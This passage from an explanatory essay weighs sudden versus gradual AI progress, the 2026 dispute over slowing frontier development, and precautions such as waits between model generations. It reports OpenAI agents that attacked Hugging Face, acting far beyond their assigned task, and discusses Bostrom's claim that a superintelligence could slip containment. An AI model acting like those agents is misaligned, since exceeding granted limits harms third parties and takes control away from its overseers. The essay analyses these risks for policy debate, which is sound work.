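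He was right that stories are poor evidence, and his point about late surprises is a reason to doubt any scenario in which nobody notices the danger until too late. But fiction may also make AI seem less dangerous than it is. After a jump of the kind Bostrom describes, humans and AI would not be roughly equal, and there might be no contest. Developers have also broken McCarthy's rule, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had the power to act.

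### Would gradual progress be safer?

In a continuous takeoff, dangerous behaviour should first appear in systems too weak to do permanent damage. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits this expectation. The agents went far beyond their assigned task, but people detected the attack, investigated it and strengthened their safeguards. Believers in a continuous takeoff can reasonably count this as a timely warning. It is less clear how much developers can learn from such a warning if the next, stronger system fails in a different way.

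Precautions also have drawbacks. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, and that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, many people would die because of a year's delay. Suppose that a sudden jump has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and that a precaution would prevent one disaster in five. The precaution would lower the risk from 5% to 4%, which on a simple calculation justifies giving up at most 1% of what the disaster would destroy. Someone who expects the disaster to be human extinction will give up a great deal for even this small reduction, while someone who thinks the 5% is a guess will be reluctant to do so.

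The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the idea of a sudden transformation. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. New methods can appear quickly, but people still have to turn them into products, and organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit. Users are especially cautious where mistakes could kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that help society withstand accidents and misuse. They worry that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

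Their argument works well for hospitals and factories, but the self-improvement loop requires only that AI companies adopt AI quickly, and Anthropic already uses AI to write most of its code. An AI could therefore become far more capable inside a company while most of the economy still used older systems. Slow adoption elsewhere would limit the damage from ordinary mistakes, but it would help less against an AI that could break into other people's computers.

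Gradual progress can also be too fast for governments. Suppose a law takes two years to draft and pass. If the time horizon of the best AI doubles every four months, it will grow 64-fold over those two years. If the best AI could handle 12-hour tasks at the start, the best AI when the law took effect could handle 768-hour tasks, which is more than four months of full-time work.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, illustrates the same problem with a thought experiment in which the technological and political changes of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within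 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

Human thought and political timetables would not speed up to match. The paper compares this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help, but people would still have to understand the advice and agree on what to do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei similarly likens political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

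### The dispute over pacing in 2026

Amodei's September essay called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He gave two reasons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*: AI had begun to help build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how agents could exceed their instructions. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents behaving this way could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

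Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. An agreement between companies might require an exemption from American competition law, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026).

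President Trump rejected the proposed AI slowdown within two days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees AI as a contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible. Congress was divided, and Garekar thought major safety laws unlikely before a serious incident.

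Both sides were using a form of Bostrom's first argument. If a lead in AI could be decisive, a country has a strong reason to keep it, and its companies have a strong reason to take risks to do so. Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two", which is at least as long as the American lead over China that he described in November. A slowdown of that length could use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too, so he combined the slowdown with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and better protection against theft. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and the problem is manageable.

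The companies have taken some steps without waiting for a law. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety*. Six weeks is almost a quarter of a six-month lead. But Amodei still opposes a full pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

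Outsiders can't easily check such promises. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins, and that the company kept releasing new models throughout the autumn. The author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because its October share prospectus also mentioned a delay and a false statement there could have legal consequences. Mowshowitz complains that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

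Others suspect the companies' motives. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* describes the accusation that Anthropic wants rules that would protect it from competitors. It also reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. He has a financial interest too, since fewer new models could mean fewer chip orders.

OpenAI made a different proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But as the dispute over emergent abilities makes clear, prediction can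 improve smoothly while a useful or dangerous ability appears abruptly, so a model just below a threshold might be much more dangerous than developers would expect from its score. UA.News reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

### Which precautions depend on a jump?

Amodei's second essay also proposes that companies wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the next one. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days. Both the proposal and Anthropic's policy make exceptions for safety work. UA.News reports that Amodei compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

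The rule would set a minimum wait between generations of AI. With a 14-day wait, Chalmers's series of 49 small improvements would take at least 1.9 years. A 60-day wait would stretch the series to eight years and a 90-day wait to twelve. The rule is a good precaution against a rapid loop because it limits how often new generations appear. But it doesn't limit how much each generation improves, so it is a poor precaution against a late breakthrough. If one missing component made an AI a hundred times as able in a single generation, the waiting period would begin after the jump had happened.

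A sudden jump would require precautions before training. Amodei's first principle would make companies assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally or releasing it. This matters most if a model could become dangerous before anyone could test it. Even good containment might then fail. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's argument, explains that Bostrom thinks containment is unreliable because a superintelligence may find ways to act that people haven't thought of. He concludes that developers must give it suitable goals, and after a jump they might get only one attempt.

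| Precaution | If AI jumps | If AI improves in small steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | May come too late | Can catch faults while the AI is weak |
| Risk assessment before training | Essential, but hard to do well | Easier, because earlier models are a guide |
| A wait between generations | Little use against one large step | Slows the loop |
| Protecting software from theft | Stops a dangerous AI from spreading | Preserves a lead that the developer can spend on safety |
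| Keeping vital services able to run without AI | May not be enough | Allows people to switch off a faulty system |

Most of these precautions are worth having whether progress is sudden or gradual, though they would serve different purposes in each case. Research on AI's goals is also useful in both cases, but it would have to succeed before a sudden jump, while under gradual progress it could proceed by correcting mistakes. Some political measures also have to come early in either case. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of an agreement to share power, which is much easier to reach before anyone knows who will have the most.

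A long halt to training is the precaution most likely to backfire, because it could create a hardware overhang. If computing power kept growing by 77% a year, companies would have about three times as much for their next model after two years without training. That could turn gradual progress into a jump. During a six-week delay, computing power would grow by only about 7%.
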